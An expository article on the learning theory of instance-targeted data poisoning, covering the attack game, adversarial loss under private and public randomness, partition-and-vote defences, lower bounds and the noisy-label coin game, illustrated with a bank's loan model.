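# Randomized learners that resist poisoning of predictions at a single test point

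## The attack, the learner and how error is counted

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning system's training examples. In an instance-targeted attack, the attacker knows one input the system will be given and changes a small share of the training examples so that the trained system gets that input wrong. Predictions on other inputs may stay the same, so an ordinary accuracy test can miss the attack. Researchers study how low a learning algorithm can keep its error when any input might be the target. This depends on how many examples the attacker can change, how rich a set of rules the algorithm chooses from and, when the labels in the data are noisy, whether the algorithm makes random choices.

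*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) includes among its motivating cases a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data. Suppose the bank trains a model on 10,000 past loans, each recorded as a borrower's file and a label, 1 for repaid and 0 for defaulted. An applicant with a weak file has a friend at a broker that supplies records to the bank, and the friend can rewrite 100 of them. She wants to change the model's prediction for her own file, not ruin the model, so she wants all 100 records to describe people much like herself and carry the label 1 when the bank trains.

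Poisoning differs from noise, according to Diochnos (2026) in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, because a poisoner has a budget in advance and picks which examples to change. Noise corrupts examples at random, as when a clerk mistypes one record in fifty. Poisoning also differs from an evasion attack, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters the test input.

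### The game

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, write the attack as a game with a strict order of moves.

1. The attacker fixes a probability distribution D over labelled examples (x, y), where x is an input and y is 0 or 1.
2. Chance draws a training sample S of n examples, and one test example (x, y), all independently from D.
3. The attacker looks at S and at (x, y), and replaces up to ηn of the training examples with anything she likes. The result is the poisoned sample S′.
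4. The learner, meaning the training algorithm, takes S′ and outputs a hypothesis, a function that gives every input a label.
5. The learner fails if the hypothesis gives x a label other than y.

The number η is the poisoning budget. In the loan example, η is 0.01 and ηn is 100. The attacker knows the training algorithm, the test input and its true label, while the learner is trained without any information about which input will be tested. The attacker also chooses D, so a guarantee against her must hold for every distribution. In practice, an attacker would not choose the distribution of a bank's applicants.

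The attacker must commit to the distribution D before the learner draws any random bits. Some learners use such bits, for instance to pick a subset of the data, and in one version of the game the attacker gets to see them. Once she sees the bits, the learner is in effect a fixed rule, and if she could still choose D, she could look for a distribution on which that rule does badly. Because D is already fixed, she can fit only her replacements to the bits.

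The third move has other versions. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) also defines attackers who add examples, remove them or flip their labels, and lets the attacker shuffle the sample afterwards. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) allows only label changes, and proves that even then, computing how many changes a given dataset can withstand at a given test point is NP-complete. The main results here concern replacement in place, which is harsh because the attacker knows the target. According to *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026), if the attacker had to corrupt the data without that knowledge, the best achievable error would be 2η for fixed predictions and 1.5η for randomized ones, however complicated the rules.

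### Training error, population error and the class of rules

A hypothesis h has two error rates. Its training error is the fraction of the sample that it gets wrong, and its population error is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong:

$$L_S(h)=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : h(x_i)\neq y_i\},\qquad L_D(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x)\neq y].$$

The learner can compute the training error on the sample it receives, but it can only estimate the population error, and under attack it has to do so from corrupted data.

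No learner can do well on every distribution in absolute terms, so theorists compare it with a fixed set of rules, the hypothesis class H. For the bank, H might contain every rule of the form "approve if income is above c", one rule for each cut-off c. The lowest population error that rules in H can reach on the clean distribution is called OPT:

$$\mathrm{OPT}=\inf_{h\in H} L_D(h).$$

The VC dimension d measures how rich H is, as the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in H can label in every possible way. For the income cut-offs, d is 1, because a single income can get either label, depending on where the cut-off lies, but no cut-off approves the lower of two incomes and rejects the higher. If H instead contains every rule of the form "approve if income lies between a and b", d is 2, because two incomes can get all four combinations of labels, but no interval approves the outer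 two of three incomes and rejects the middle one. Linear scoring rules over m numerical features, with a free threshold, have d = m + 1, so d is 21 for a bank that scores on 20 features.

In the realizable setting OPT is zero, meaning H contains rules whose error on D is zero or arbitrarily close to zero. The agnostic setting makes no assumption about OPT. The difference matters in practice because two borrowers can have identical files, yet one repays and the other defaults. If every file in D has a 10% chance of default, no rule can get below 10% error, so OPT is at least 0.1. Diochnos notes that the agnostic setting covers this case directly, since D may attach different labels to the same input.

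A learner is proper if its output always belongs to H, and improper otherwise. Even a learner that takes a majority vote of rules in H can be improper. Suppose three interval rules approve incomes from 0 to 2, 4 to 6 and 0 to 6 respectively. Their majority vote approves 0 to 2 and 4 to 6 but rejects the gap between, which no interval rule does. A randomized proper learner draws one member of H at random, with probabilities that depend on the data, so the bank always gets a single rule of the form it asked for.

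### Adversarial loss with hidden and with visible random bits

Write r for the learner's random bits and A_r(S) for the hypothesis that the learner outputs from sample S when it uses those bits. Write B_η(S) for the set of all samples that differ from S in at most ηn places, which is everything that the attacker can turn S into. With private randomness, the attacker picks her replacements without seeing r. The adversarial loss is then

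$$L^{\mathrm{priv}}_{D,\eta}(A,n)=\mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{S'\in B_\eta(S)}\Pr_r\big[A_r(S')(x)\neq y\big]\Big].$$

Reading from the inside out: for each possible poisoned sample, take the probability over r that the learner errs on x; let the attacker choose the sample that makes this probability largest; then average over the clean sample and the test example. With public randomness the attacker sees r first, so the average over r moves outside her choice:

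$$L^{\mathrm{pub}}_{D,\eta}(A,n)=\mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\sup_{S'\in B_\eta(S)}\mathbf{1}\big[A_r(S')(x)\neq y\big]\Big].$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the learner errs and 0 when it does not. The public loss is never smaller than the private loss, because an attacker who sees r can always ignore it. For a deterministic learner, which has no random bits, the two are equal.

For some learners the gap is very large. Suppose a learner picks one training record at random and gives that record's label to every input, and every label in D is 1. With 10,000 records and a budget of 1%, an attacker who cannot see the pick changes 100 labels to 0 and succeeds with probability 0.01, so the private loss is 0.01. An attacker who can see the pick changes that record's label and succeeds every time, so the public loss is 1.

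Excess error is adversarial loss minus OPT, so it compares a learner under attack with the best rule on clean data. Gao and colleagues explain why it would be awkward to compare with the best adversarial loss instead. A hypothesis has no adversarial loss of its own, because the attacker acts before the learner has chosen one. Only a whole learning algorithm has such a loss, and for any single distribution there may be an algorithm that happens to suit it.

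For a deterministic learner, an adversarial loss of 5% means that in 5% of draws of a sample and an applicant, some change to the sample within the budget leads to a wrong decision. The change can differ from one applicant to the next, so there may be no single poisoned dataset on which the bank misjudges 5% of applicants. A low loss means that few applicants are vulnerable, but any particular applicant may still be one of them, including one who is planning an attack.

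### Clean error plus stability

Adversarial loss is hard to bound directly. Hanneke and colleagues split it into two parts that are easier to handle. One part is the clean loss, the learner's expected error on a test example when nobody attacks:

$$L_D(A,n)=\mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\Pr_r[A_r(S)(x)\neq y].$$

The other is prediction stability, which ignores the true label and measures how often the attacker can alter the prediction at all:

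$$\lambda_n(A\mid D,\eta)=\mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{S'\in B_\eta(S)}\Pr_r\big[A_r(S')(x)\neq A_r(S)(x)\big]\Big].$$

Despite the name, a low value is the good one. The inequality that most of the theory rests on is

$$L^{\mathrm{priv}}_{D,\eta}(A,n)\;\le\;L_D(A,n)+\lambda_n(A\mid D,\eta).$$

The proof takes a few lines. Fix a clean sample S, a test example (x, y), a poisoned sample S′ and the random bits r. If the learner errs on x after training on S′, then either it would have erred after training on S too, or its prediction on x has changed. So, over the draw of r,

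$$\Pr_r[A_r(S')(x)\neq y]\le \Pr_r[A_r(S)(x)\neq y]+\Pr_r[A_r(S')(x)\neq A_r(S)(x)].$$

When the attacker chooses S′ to maximize the left side, the first term on the right does not change because it does not involve S′, and the second term is at most its maximum over S′. Averaging over S and (x, y) gives the inequality. Subtracting OPT from both sides shows that the excess error under attack is at most the excess error without an attack plus the stability. The same argument covers public randomness, provided that the attacker in the stability term also chooses S′ after seeing r.

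A learner needs both stability and accuracy. A bank that rejects everybody is perfectly stable, with λ equal to 0, because no change to the records alters any decision. But if 60% of applicants would repay, its error is 0.6 whether or not anyone attacks, and in the realizable setting all of that is excess. The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each applicant the label of the most similar past borrower, has the opposite problem. Suppose the files contain continuous measurements, so that no two are identical, and the labels follow some simple noiseless pattern. With enough records, the rule's clean error is close to zero. But the attacker can replace a single record with an exact copy of the target's file that has the wrong label. That copy becomes the nearest neighbour, so the rule fails on every target she picks and its adversarial loss is 1.

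For deterministic learners, adversarial loss is also at least as large as the stability term λ. If the attacker can change the prediction on x, one of the two predictions is wrong, and she can produce it by either changing the data or leaving it alone. Chornomaz and colleagues state this lower bound for randomized learners too, but it can fail when the randomness is private. Suppose the learner tosses a fair coin, predicting the first training label on heads and the opposite label on tails. It is right half the time whatever the attacker does, so its private adversarial loss is 1/2. Yet changing the first label reverses the prediction for each outcome of the coin, so λ is 1. Their bound on the error needs only the upper bound on adversarial loss, which always holds. The example also shows that λ depends on how a learner uses its random bits across different samples, so two learners can predict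 1 with identical probabilities on every sample and still have different values of λ.

### The smallest sample that an attacker can touch

An attacker with budget η can replace ηn of the n records in a sample, rounded down, so she can replace none if n is below 1/η. At η = 0.001, for example, she can replace one record in a sample of 1,000 but none in a sample of 999. Below the threshold the problem is ordinary learning, where the optimal excess error in the agnostic setting is of order √(d/n), as Chornomaz and colleagues point out. The theorems about poisoning therefore require n ≥ 1/η.

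Above the threshold, more data does not weaken the attack, because the number of records the attacker can corrupt grows in proportion to the sample. At the same η, the attacker can corrupt 1,000 of a million records. The excess error shrinks towards zero in ordinary learning as the sample grows, but it may not do so against a fixed η, so the question is what level it settles at.

### From a taxonomy to a theorem

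The vocabulary goes back to a computer security paper, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, in which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) used a system that learns to detect network intrusions as their running example. They called an attack causative if it alters the training data and exploratory if it only probes the trained system. They also placed attacks on a scale from targeted, aimed at one point or a few, to indiscriminate. They proposed randomization as a defence against targeted causative attacks. To change one prediction, the attacker has to push the boundary between the two labels past one point, and if the learner places that boundary partly at random, she has to push it further to be sure of succeeding. They added that randomization would raise the learner's error when there is no attack, and they left the right amount as an open problem.

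Their one worked calculation concerned a very simple learner, a detector that accepts any point within a fixed distance of the average of its past data and then retrains on what it has accepted. If it starts from N honest points, an attacker who wants to move its centre by D times that distance must add at least N(e^D − 1) points, or about 6.4N for D = 2. The calculation covers only this algorithm and leaves open whether another could make the attack hopeless.

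Learning theorists had been asking that kind of question since the 1980s, but about attackers who do not know the test input. Gao and colleagues were among the first to formalize it for attackers who do. A class is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some learner, given enough clean data from any realizable distribution, almost certainly gets its error as low as one likes. They proved that every such class stays learnable under instance-targeted poisoning as long as the number b of examples that the attacker may replace is a vanishing fraction of n. For example, b = √n is small enough because √n/n goes to zero as n grows.

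If the random bits are private, the algorithm could hardly be simpler. Draw k of the n training examples at random, run an ordinary learner on those and ignore the rest. The inequality above gives a quick version of the analysis. With the same random draw, the prediction can change only if the draw includes a poisoned example, and the chance of that is at most kb/n. So

$$\text{adversarial loss}\;\le\;\text{clean loss with } k \text{ examples}\;+\;\frac{kb}{n}.$$

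Gao and colleagues set k = √(n/b). The last term becomes √(b/n), which goes to zero, while k grows without limit, so the clean loss also goes to zero. With a million records of which 100 may be bad, the learner trains on 100 and draws a bad one with probability at most 0.01. If the ordinary learner is proper, so is this one. The method fails against an attacker who sees the draw, since in this example she can replace all 100 chosen records. For that case, Gao and colleagues train many models on separate pieces of the data and combine their predictions by vote, which gives up properness.

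Their theorems cover the realizable setting, and they define the agnostic version only in a remark, although Chornomaz and colleagues credit them with both. That credit is defensible for private randomness, because nothing in the displayed bound requires clean labels. The more serious limit is that b must be a vanishing fraction of n. If b is a fixed fraction ηn, then √(n/b) is 1/√η however large n becomes, and at η = 0.01 the learner would train on ten examples. A better choice of k helps somewhat. With noisy labels the clean excess is of order √(d/k), and balancing that against kη gives a total of order (dη)^(1/3). This is well above the √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, that Chornomaz and colleagues later reached.

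Gao and colleagues also proved a negative result for attackers who control a constant fraction of the data. Even if that fraction is tiny, the adversarial loss comes arbitrarily close to 1 for any learner whose error goes to zero on every realizable distribution. In the construction, one circle lies above another, with label 1 on the upper circle and label 0 on the lower. The attacker flips the labels on a short arc around the target and on the opposite arc of the other circle. A steeply tilted plane through the point midway between the circles can cut off exactly those two arcs, so it fits the flipped data perfectly. The poisoned sample therefore looks exactly like a clean sample from a different realizable distribution, and a learner that succeeds on that distribution must get the target wrong.

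The argument applies only to learners required to reach zero error in the limit. It does not cover an algorithm that drops this requirement and so does not fit patterns as small as the attacker's budget. A year later, Hanneke and colleagues used a deterministic learner of this kind to get an error of order ηd in the realizable setting.

### What a designer has to settle first

Before the bank can choose an algorithm from this literature, it has to answer some questions about itself, starting with the attacker's budget, η. The learners take η as an input, so the bank has to estimate in advance what share of its records an outsider could rewrite. If the broker with the corruptible employee supplies 1% of the files, 1% is a sensible starting estimate. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. An estimate that is too high reduces accuracy even without an attack, because the learner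 then fits real patterns less closely.

Label noise determines whether a deterministic learner is enough. Lending data almost certainly has an OPT well above zero, so a guarantee for the realizable setting is of little use. If the bank uses a randomized learner, it has to consider who can see the random bits. A seed in a public code repository is visible, and so is one that the bank reuses every time it retrains if an insider can look it up. Fresh bits are private if the bank draws them after the data are final and never publishes them.

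The remaining choice is whether the learner must be proper, meaning that its output must belong to H. A vote among hundreds of models may be acceptable for filtering spam, but a lender that owes rejected applicants an explanation may need one scoring rule that a person can read. Hanneke and colleagues mention interpretability and the computation needed to make predictions as reasons to want a proper learner.

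## Clean labels: splitting the data and taking a vote

When labels are clean, a bank can defend itself with an ordinary learner and a majority vote. It splits its records into many separate blocks, trains one model on each block, and has the models vote on each applicant. An altered record can affect only the model trained on its block, so an applicant who alters 100 records controls at most 100 votes. If there are 700 models and nearly all of the other 600 classify her correctly, the majority vote is still correct and her attack fails.

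Gao and colleagues had already used such a vote against attackers whose share of the data shrinks to zero. Hanneke and colleagues chose the block size more carefully and got a guarantee against a fixed share η. Their algorithm, Stable Partition and Vote, takes the budget η, a sample of n ≥ 1/η records, and an ordinary learning algorithm, called the base learner.

1. Cut the sample, in the order in which it arrives, into about 7ηn consecutive blocks of about 1/(7η) records each. If a smaller block is left over at the end, ignore it.
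2. Train the base learner on each block separately.
3. Give each input the label that most of the resulting hypotheses give it.

As long as the base learner is deterministic, nothing in these steps is random, so there are no bits for the attacker to see.

The block size depends on η but not on n, so for a given η, a larger sample adds voters without changing how error-prone each one is. This is how the algorithm avoids Gao and colleagues' negative result for a fixed share of bad data.

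Using consecutive blocks relies on the rule that the attacker replaces records in place. If she could delete the first record instead, every later record would move up one position and every block would change. To defend against deletions, the bank would have to assign records to blocks by their content, so that deleting one record leaves the others in their blocks.

### Why the vote survives

Let t be the number of voting blocks, let h₁, …, h_t be the hypotheses that the base learner would produce from the clean blocks, and let ε be its expected error after training on one clean block. For a test example (x, y), the share of hypotheses that would be wrong without any attack is

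$$W=\frac{1}{t}\,\#\{i : h_i(x)\neq y\}.$$

Each hypothesis is wrong with probability at most ε, so by linearity of expectation the mean of W is at most ε. This step does not require the votes to be independent. They may not be, because all t hypotheses classify the same applicant, and an unusual file may cause most of them to err together.

Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average. Here it gives

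$$\Pr[W\ge 1/6]\le 6\varepsilon.$$

Now let the attacker in. Her ηn replacements fall in at most ηn blocks. The number of voting blocks is more than 7ηn − 1, and this is at least 6ηn because ηn ≥ 1. She therefore touches at most one block in six. Suppose W is below 1/6 and, at worst, every hypothesis from a touched block is wrong. The share of wrong votes is then below 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, and the majority is still right. The attacker can win only when W is at least 1/6, so

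$$\text{adversarial loss}\le 6\varepsilon.$$

Knowing the target does not help the attacker here. Whether W is below 1/6 depends only on the clean sample and the test example, and when it is, the attack fails for every poisoned sample within the budget.

The bound holds for any base learner and any distribution. To get a number out of it, Hanneke and colleagues use the one-inclusion graph algorithm, whose expected error after m clean records is at most d/(m + 1) in the realizable setting. With blocks of about 1/(7η) records, this is at most 7ηd, and the result is

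$$\text{adversarial loss}\le 6\cdot 7\eta d=42\,\eta d.$$

### A million records, a hundred of them bad

Suppose n = 1,000,000, η = 0.0001 and d = 10, which is the VC dimension of linear scoring rules on nine features. The algorithm makes 700 blocks of 1,428 or 1,429 records. A model trained on one clean block errs with probability at most 10/1,429, or about 0.007. The attacker can replace 100 records, which corrupts at most 100 of the 700 votes, or one in seven. The bound 42ηd is 0.042, so in at least 95.8% of draws of a sample and an applicant, no set of 100 replacements leads to a wrong decision.

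A direct count gives a tighter bound than the proof does. The vote is wrong only if at least 350 of the 700 models are wrong. The attacker can account for at most 100 of these, so at least 250 models must be wrong without her influence. By Markov's inequality, the probability of that is at most 0.007 × 700/250, or about 0.02. The number 7 is not the best choice either. With 400 blocks of 2,500 records, each model's error falls to about 0.004, the attacker controls a quarter of the votes, and another quarter must be wrong without her influence. This gives a bound of 0.004 × 4 = 0.016, or 16ηd in general, ignoring rounding. No other number of blocks gives a smaller bound within this argument. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimize their constants and list the exact constant as an open problem.

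Even the bound 16ηd is useful only when ηd is small. The bank in the opening example has 10,000 loans, a budget of 1% and perhaps 20 features, so d is 21. Then 42ηd is 8.8 and 16ηd is 3.4. Both exceed 1, so neither tells us anything about a probability. To bring 42ηd down to 5% with the same 100 bad records, the bank would need about 1.8 million loans. If it used only an income cut-off, with d = 1, the finer count would give about 0.15 on its existing data.

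### The learner inside each block

The base learner must do well on small samples, and an arbitrary rule that fits the block perfectly may not be good enough. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues note in *Majority-of-Three* (2024) that the expected error of such a rule can exceed the optimum by a factor of order ln(m/d). For blocks of 1,429 records and d = 10, ln(m/d) is about 5.

The one-inclusion graph removes the logarithm. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published the analysis in 1994, and *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (Dughmi, 2025) gives an accessible account. The m borrowers in a block and the new applicant give m + 1 files, whose labels we ignore. Each node of the graph is a way that some rule in H labels these files, and an edge joins two labellings if they differ on exactly one file.

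Suppose one label is hidden and the learner must predict it. If only one labelling fits the visible labels, the answer is certain. Otherwise exactly two fit, and they share an edge. Predicting the label means choosing one end of that edge, so a learner is completely described by an arrow on every edge, pointing to the end it would choose. If a particular labelling is the truth, the learner errs on exactly those files whose arrows point away from it. All m + 1 files were drawn at random in the same way, so the applicant is equally likely to be any of them. The probability of an error is therefore the number of arrows leaving the true labelling, divided by m + 1.

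The problem is now to draw the arrows so that no labelling has many outgoing ones. Haussler and his co-authors proved that in any group of labellings from H, the number of edges between members is at most d times the number of members. A version of Hall's marriage theorem then lets us assign each edge to one of its two ends so that no labelling is assigned more than d edges. If each arrow points away from the end its edge is assigned to, every labelling has at most d outgoing arrows, which gives the error bound d/(m + 1).

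For income cut-offs, the possible labellings form a single chain from "reject everybody" to "approve everybody", each approving one more income than the last. If every arrow points towards fewer approvals, the learner rejects the applicant whenever the records are consistent with either decision. It then errs only if the hidden file has the lowest income among those who repay, which happens with probability at most 1/(m + 1).

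This algorithm is impractical at scale. For d = 10 and blocks of 1,429 records, the graph can have about 10²⁵ nodes, and the algorithm must build a new graph for each of the 700 blocks every time it classifies an applicant. Dughmi describes such graphs more as abstractions for mathematical study than as practical data structures.

For linear scoring rules, a support vector machine can replace the one-inclusion algorithm and takes little computation. It picks the separating boundary that lies farthest from the nearest records. With k features, at most k + 1 records determine that boundary, and removing any other record leaves it unchanged. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, recall that this property implies an expected error of at most (k + 1)/(m + 1) after m clean records. Since d = k + 1, this equals the one-inclusion bound.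 A bank with linearly separable data could therefore run a support vector machine in each block and keep the guarantee of 42ηd.

For other classes, the bank can add a second layer of voting. Aden-Ali and colleagues split a sample into three equal parts, run the same algorithm on each part to find any rule in H that fits it perfectly, and take the majority vote of the three rules. The expected error is of order d/m, without the logarithm. Stable Partition and Vote would then train 2,100 models on about 476 records each. The attacker gains nothing from the extra split, because one changed record still affects only one block. The error bound now includes an unspecified constant, so it is still of order ηd, but the figure of 0.042 no longer applies. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) have since proved in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* that the method is also optimal with high probability, although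 the poisoning argument needs only the expected error.

### Rare inputs put a floor under the error

No learner can improve on the order ηd. Hanneke and colleagues prove that against every learner there is a realizable distribution on which its adversarial loss is at least

$$\min\left\{\frac{\eta d}{32},\ \frac{1}{100}\right\}.$$

(Their theorem, read literally, names one distribution that is bad for every learner. The proof chooses the labels to suit the learner, and it has to, because a learner that always outputs the correct rule for one distribution makes no errors on it.)

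The construction starts with d ≥ 2 inputs that the rules in H can label in every possible way. One input is common, and each of the others is rare, with probability η/2. A separate fair coin flip fixes each input's label before sampling begins. For every outcome of the flips, some rule in H fits all the labels, so the setting is realizable.

The test input is one of the rare ones with probability η(d − 1)/2. On average, a given rare input appears ηn/2 times in the training sample, so by Markov's inequality it appears at most ηn times with probability at least 1/2. In that case, the attacker can afford to rewrite every copy. Suppose she labels them all 0. The learner now receives the same data whether the true label is 0 or 1, and the other inputs carry no information about it, since their coins were separate. It is wrong half the time. Multiplying the three factors gives

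$$\frac{\eta(d-1)}{2}\cdot\frac12\cdot\frac12=\frac{\eta(d-1)}{8}.$$

Hanneke and colleagues do the last step by cases, which loses a factor of two and leaves η(d − 1)/16. They simplify this to ηd/32. In the example with a million records, each rare input has probability 0.00005 and appears about 50 times, so 100 changes are usually enough to cover every copy of a given rare input.

Randomization does not help against this attack. A learner that predicts 1 with probability p is still wrong half the time on average, because the true label is set by a fair coin flip and cannot be inferred from the poisoned data. The attacker does not need to see the learner's random bits, so the bound holds under both private and public randomness. With clean labels, a randomized learner can therefore improve on a deterministic one by at most a constant factor.

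For d = 1, this construction does not have enough inputs, so the proof requires the class to contain two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another. Some condition is necessary because, if H contains just two rules that disagree everywhere, any clean record identifies the right one, and an attacker who controls less than half the data cannot prevent the learner from identifying it.

The constants in the upper and lower bounds remain far apart. In the worked example, the direct calculation gives a lower bound of about 0.0001, while the best version of the upper bound is 0.016, more than 100 times larger. The theory establishes how the error grows with η and d, but not where the bank's error falls within this range.

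### Turning the vote back into one rule

The vote is generally improper. For example, a majority vote of 700 linear scoring rules can have a jagged boundary that no single set of weights reproduces. Income cut-offs are an exception, because their majority vote is the same as the median cut-off.

Hanneke and colleagues also have a proper variant, which looks for a single rule in H that agrees with the majority vote wherever the majority is large enough. The required size depends on the projection number of the class, k_p. This is the smallest ℓ ≥ 2 such that, for every finite collection of rules from H, some single rule in H agrees with the collection's majority on every input where fewer than a fraction 1/ℓ of the collection's rules vote against the majority.

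The three interval rules from the previous section, which approved incomes from 0 to 2, from 4 to 6 and from 0 to 6, illustrate the definition. At most one of the three dissents at any income, so ℓ = 2 would require an interval that matches the majority everywhere, and no interval does. With ℓ = 3, only the incomes where the rules are unanimous count. These are the incomes outside the range 0 to 6, which all three rules reject, so any interval inside that range works. According to Bousquet and colleagues, the projection number of intervals is 3, once the class includes limiting cases such as the empty and unbounded intervals. For cut-offs it is 2.

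The projection number can also be infinite. Suppose each rule in H approves exactly one file and rejects all others. Among 1,000 different rules from H, the majority rejects every file, and at most one rule disagrees with the majority on any given file. Yet no rule in H rejects every file, and larger collections rule out every finite ℓ in the same way. Bousquet and colleagues point out that adding the single rule "reject every file" brings the projection number down to 2, so an infinite value can be an artefact of how one wrote down the class.

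The proper algorithm needs a larger majority, so the bank must use more and smaller blocks. It makes about 5k_pηn blocks of about 1/(5k_pη) records and trains a proper base learner on each. The attacker can affect at most a fraction 1/(4k_p) of the blocks. By Markov's inequality, the share of models that would be wrong about the applicant without an attack is below 1/(4k_p), except with probability at most 4k_pε. When the share is below this threshold, less than a fraction 1/(2k_p) of the votes are wrong after the attack. The majority is then correct and large enough that the chosen rule from H must agree with it. The adversarial loss is therefore at most 4k_pε.

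With a support vector machine in each block, ε is at most 5k_pηd, and the bound for linear rules becomes

$$4k_p\cdot 5k_p\eta d=20\,\eta d\,k_p^2.$$

One factor of k_p comes from the smaller blocks and the other from the stricter requirement on the vote. For linear rules, also called halfspaces, Hanneke and colleagues take k_p to be d and state the result as 20ηd³. Bousquet and colleagues give the value of k_p as d + 1. With that value, the argument gives 20ηd(d + 1)², which is of the same order.

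Using a single rule makes the guarantee much weaker. In the example with a million records and d = 10, the algorithm makes 5,500 blocks of about 182 records, and the bound comes to 2.4, which guarantees nothing. If the attacker could change only two records, the bound would be about 0.048, roughly what the ordinary vote guarantees when the attacker can change 100.

Nobody knows whether proper learners must have this larger error. The only lower bound for them is the general one, of order ηd, and Hanneke and colleagues left the correct power of d as an open question, which still appears to be open. In the closest later result, the randomized proper learner of Chornomaz and colleagues has an excess error of about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, for every class of finite VC dimension, whatever its projection number. For d = 10 and η = 0.0001, that expression is 0.03 before constants and logarithms.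 But it shrinks more slowly than ηd³ as η falls, and ignoring constants, ηd³ is smaller once η is below 1/d⁵.

### A few wrong labels

When OPT is above zero, a crude approach is to treat every record that disagrees with the best rule in H as if the attacker had planted it. The effective budget is then about η + OPT, and the bound is a constant times d(η + OPT). This bound multiplies OPT by both the constant and the VC dimension d, so at d = 10 the factor would be about 420.

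Hanneke and colleagues do better by leaving the vote alone and changing the base learner. The inequality that bounds adversarial loss by 6ε never used clean labels, so it is enough to find a learner with a small ε on noisy data. They take one from work that Philip Long published in 1999. It uses a larger one-inclusion graph, whose nodes are all conceivable labellings and not just those that H can produce, and it allows a labelling more outgoing arrows the farther it lies from H. Its expected error after m records is at most C(OPT + d/m) for some constant C, and the vote then satisfies

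$$\text{adversarial loss}\le 6C\cdot\mathrm{OPT}+42C\,\eta d.$$

Hanneke and colleagues do not give a value for C. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, report that Long's construction has the constant 15, which makes the guarantee 90·OPT + 630ηd. With a million records, 100 bad ones and d = 10, the second term is 0.63, so the total is below 1 only if OPT is below about 0.4%.

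Suppose the constants were much better, and the guarantee were 3·OPT plus a negligible term. If the best rule errs once in 10,000 cases, the learner under attack would err at most three times in 10,000, which few users would object to. If the best rule errs in 10% of cases, as it may in lending, the bound is 30%. At an OPT of 20%, the bound is 60%, which is worse than a coin toss, whose error no attacker can push above 50%. Any guarantee of the form C·OPT becomes useless once OPT exceeds 1/(2C). Reducing the attacker's budget η, even to almost nothing, doesn't help, because the OPT term doesn't depend on η.

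The vote itself can fail this badly. Suppose all million records show the same file and half of those borrowers repaid, so OPT is 0.5. Each of the 700 models predicts the more common label in its block, so the vote splits almost evenly, typically within about 13 votes of 350 to 350. Many blocks are also nearly tied, and the attacker can flip the predictions of about 45 of them with 100 well-placed changes. That is nearly always enough to reverse the result, so she can make the learner wrong almost every time.

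Part of the factor 6C is an artefact of the method. Mathiasen and colleagues constructed a deterministic learner whose error on clean draws is OPT plus terms that vanish as the sample grows. If the bank uses it as the base learner and makes cηn blocks instead of 7ηn, the attacker controls at most a fraction 1/c of the votes, and the same count as before gives a factor of 2c/(c − 2) on OPT. This is 2.8 for c = 7, 2.2 for c = 22 and 2.02 for c = 202. But more blocks also mean smaller blocks, so the remaining terms grow with c, and the factor and these terms can both be kept small only when η is very small. Mathiasen and colleagues prove a constant of 700 million for those terms, so for now this is a result about the limit and is of no use at the bank's scale. Hanneke and colleagues proved that no deterministic learner can guarantee less than 2·OPT.

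## Noisy labels: why a fixed rule fails and a random threshold works

With noisy labels, an attacker can make any deterministic learner wrong almost every time, even though the best rule in H is wrong at most half the time. The proof needs only one input. Suppose every borrower in the bank's records has the same file, and each repays independently with unknown probability p. Because the files are identical, only the n labels in the training sample matter, and they are like n tosses of a coin that lands on 1 with probability p. The bank has to predict one more toss.

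Hanneke and colleagues call this the coin game. The order of moves is the same as before, but choosing a distribution now means choosing only p. The coin is then tossed n + 1 times, and the last toss is the test label y. The attacker sees all the tosses and changes up to ηn of the first n.

A bank that knew p would always predict the more likely label and err with probability min(p, 1 − p). This error rate is OPT if H contains one rule that approves the file and one that rejects it. Any two different rules disagree on some input, so an attack that works in the coin game works against every class with at least two rules.

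Without an attacker, the learner can simply predict the more common label in the sample, and its error approaches OPT as n grows.

### Every deterministic learner has a tipping point

Fix a deterministic learner A, and let α(p) be the probability that it predicts 1 after n clean tosses of a coin with bias p. A particular sequence c with |c| ones has probability p^|c| (1 − p)^(n−|c|), so

$$\alpha(p)=\sum_{c\,:\,A(c)=1}p^{|c|}(1-p)^{n-|c|}.$$

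This is a polynomial in p, so it has no jumps.

At p = 0, every toss is 0. If the learner predicts 1 from a sample of all zeros, the attacker picks p = 0, and the learner errs every time even though OPT is zero and the data is not poisoned. A learner that predicts 0 from a sample of all ones fails in the same way at p = 1. Every other learner has α(0) = 0 and α(1) = 1, so by the intermediate value theorem, α(q) = 1/2 for some bias q between 0 and 1. For the majority rule, q is 1/2. For a bank that approves the file only if at least 70% of past borrowers repaid, q is about 0.7.

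The attacker picks p = q. A clean sample now leads to either prediction with probability 1/2. If the test label is 0, she wants to turn the sample into one from which the learner predicts 1, and if the test label is 1, she wants the reverse. How many tosses she has to change follows from an inequality that Talagrand (1994) proved in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*. Take any set of samples that has total probability 1/2. The probability that a random sample is b or more changes away from the set is at most

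$$2e^{-b^2/n}.$$

With b = √(n ln 2n), this equals 1/n. The attacker can therefore force either prediction with probability at least 1 − 1/n. The test toss is independent of the training tosses, so the learner's error is also at least 1 − 1/n.

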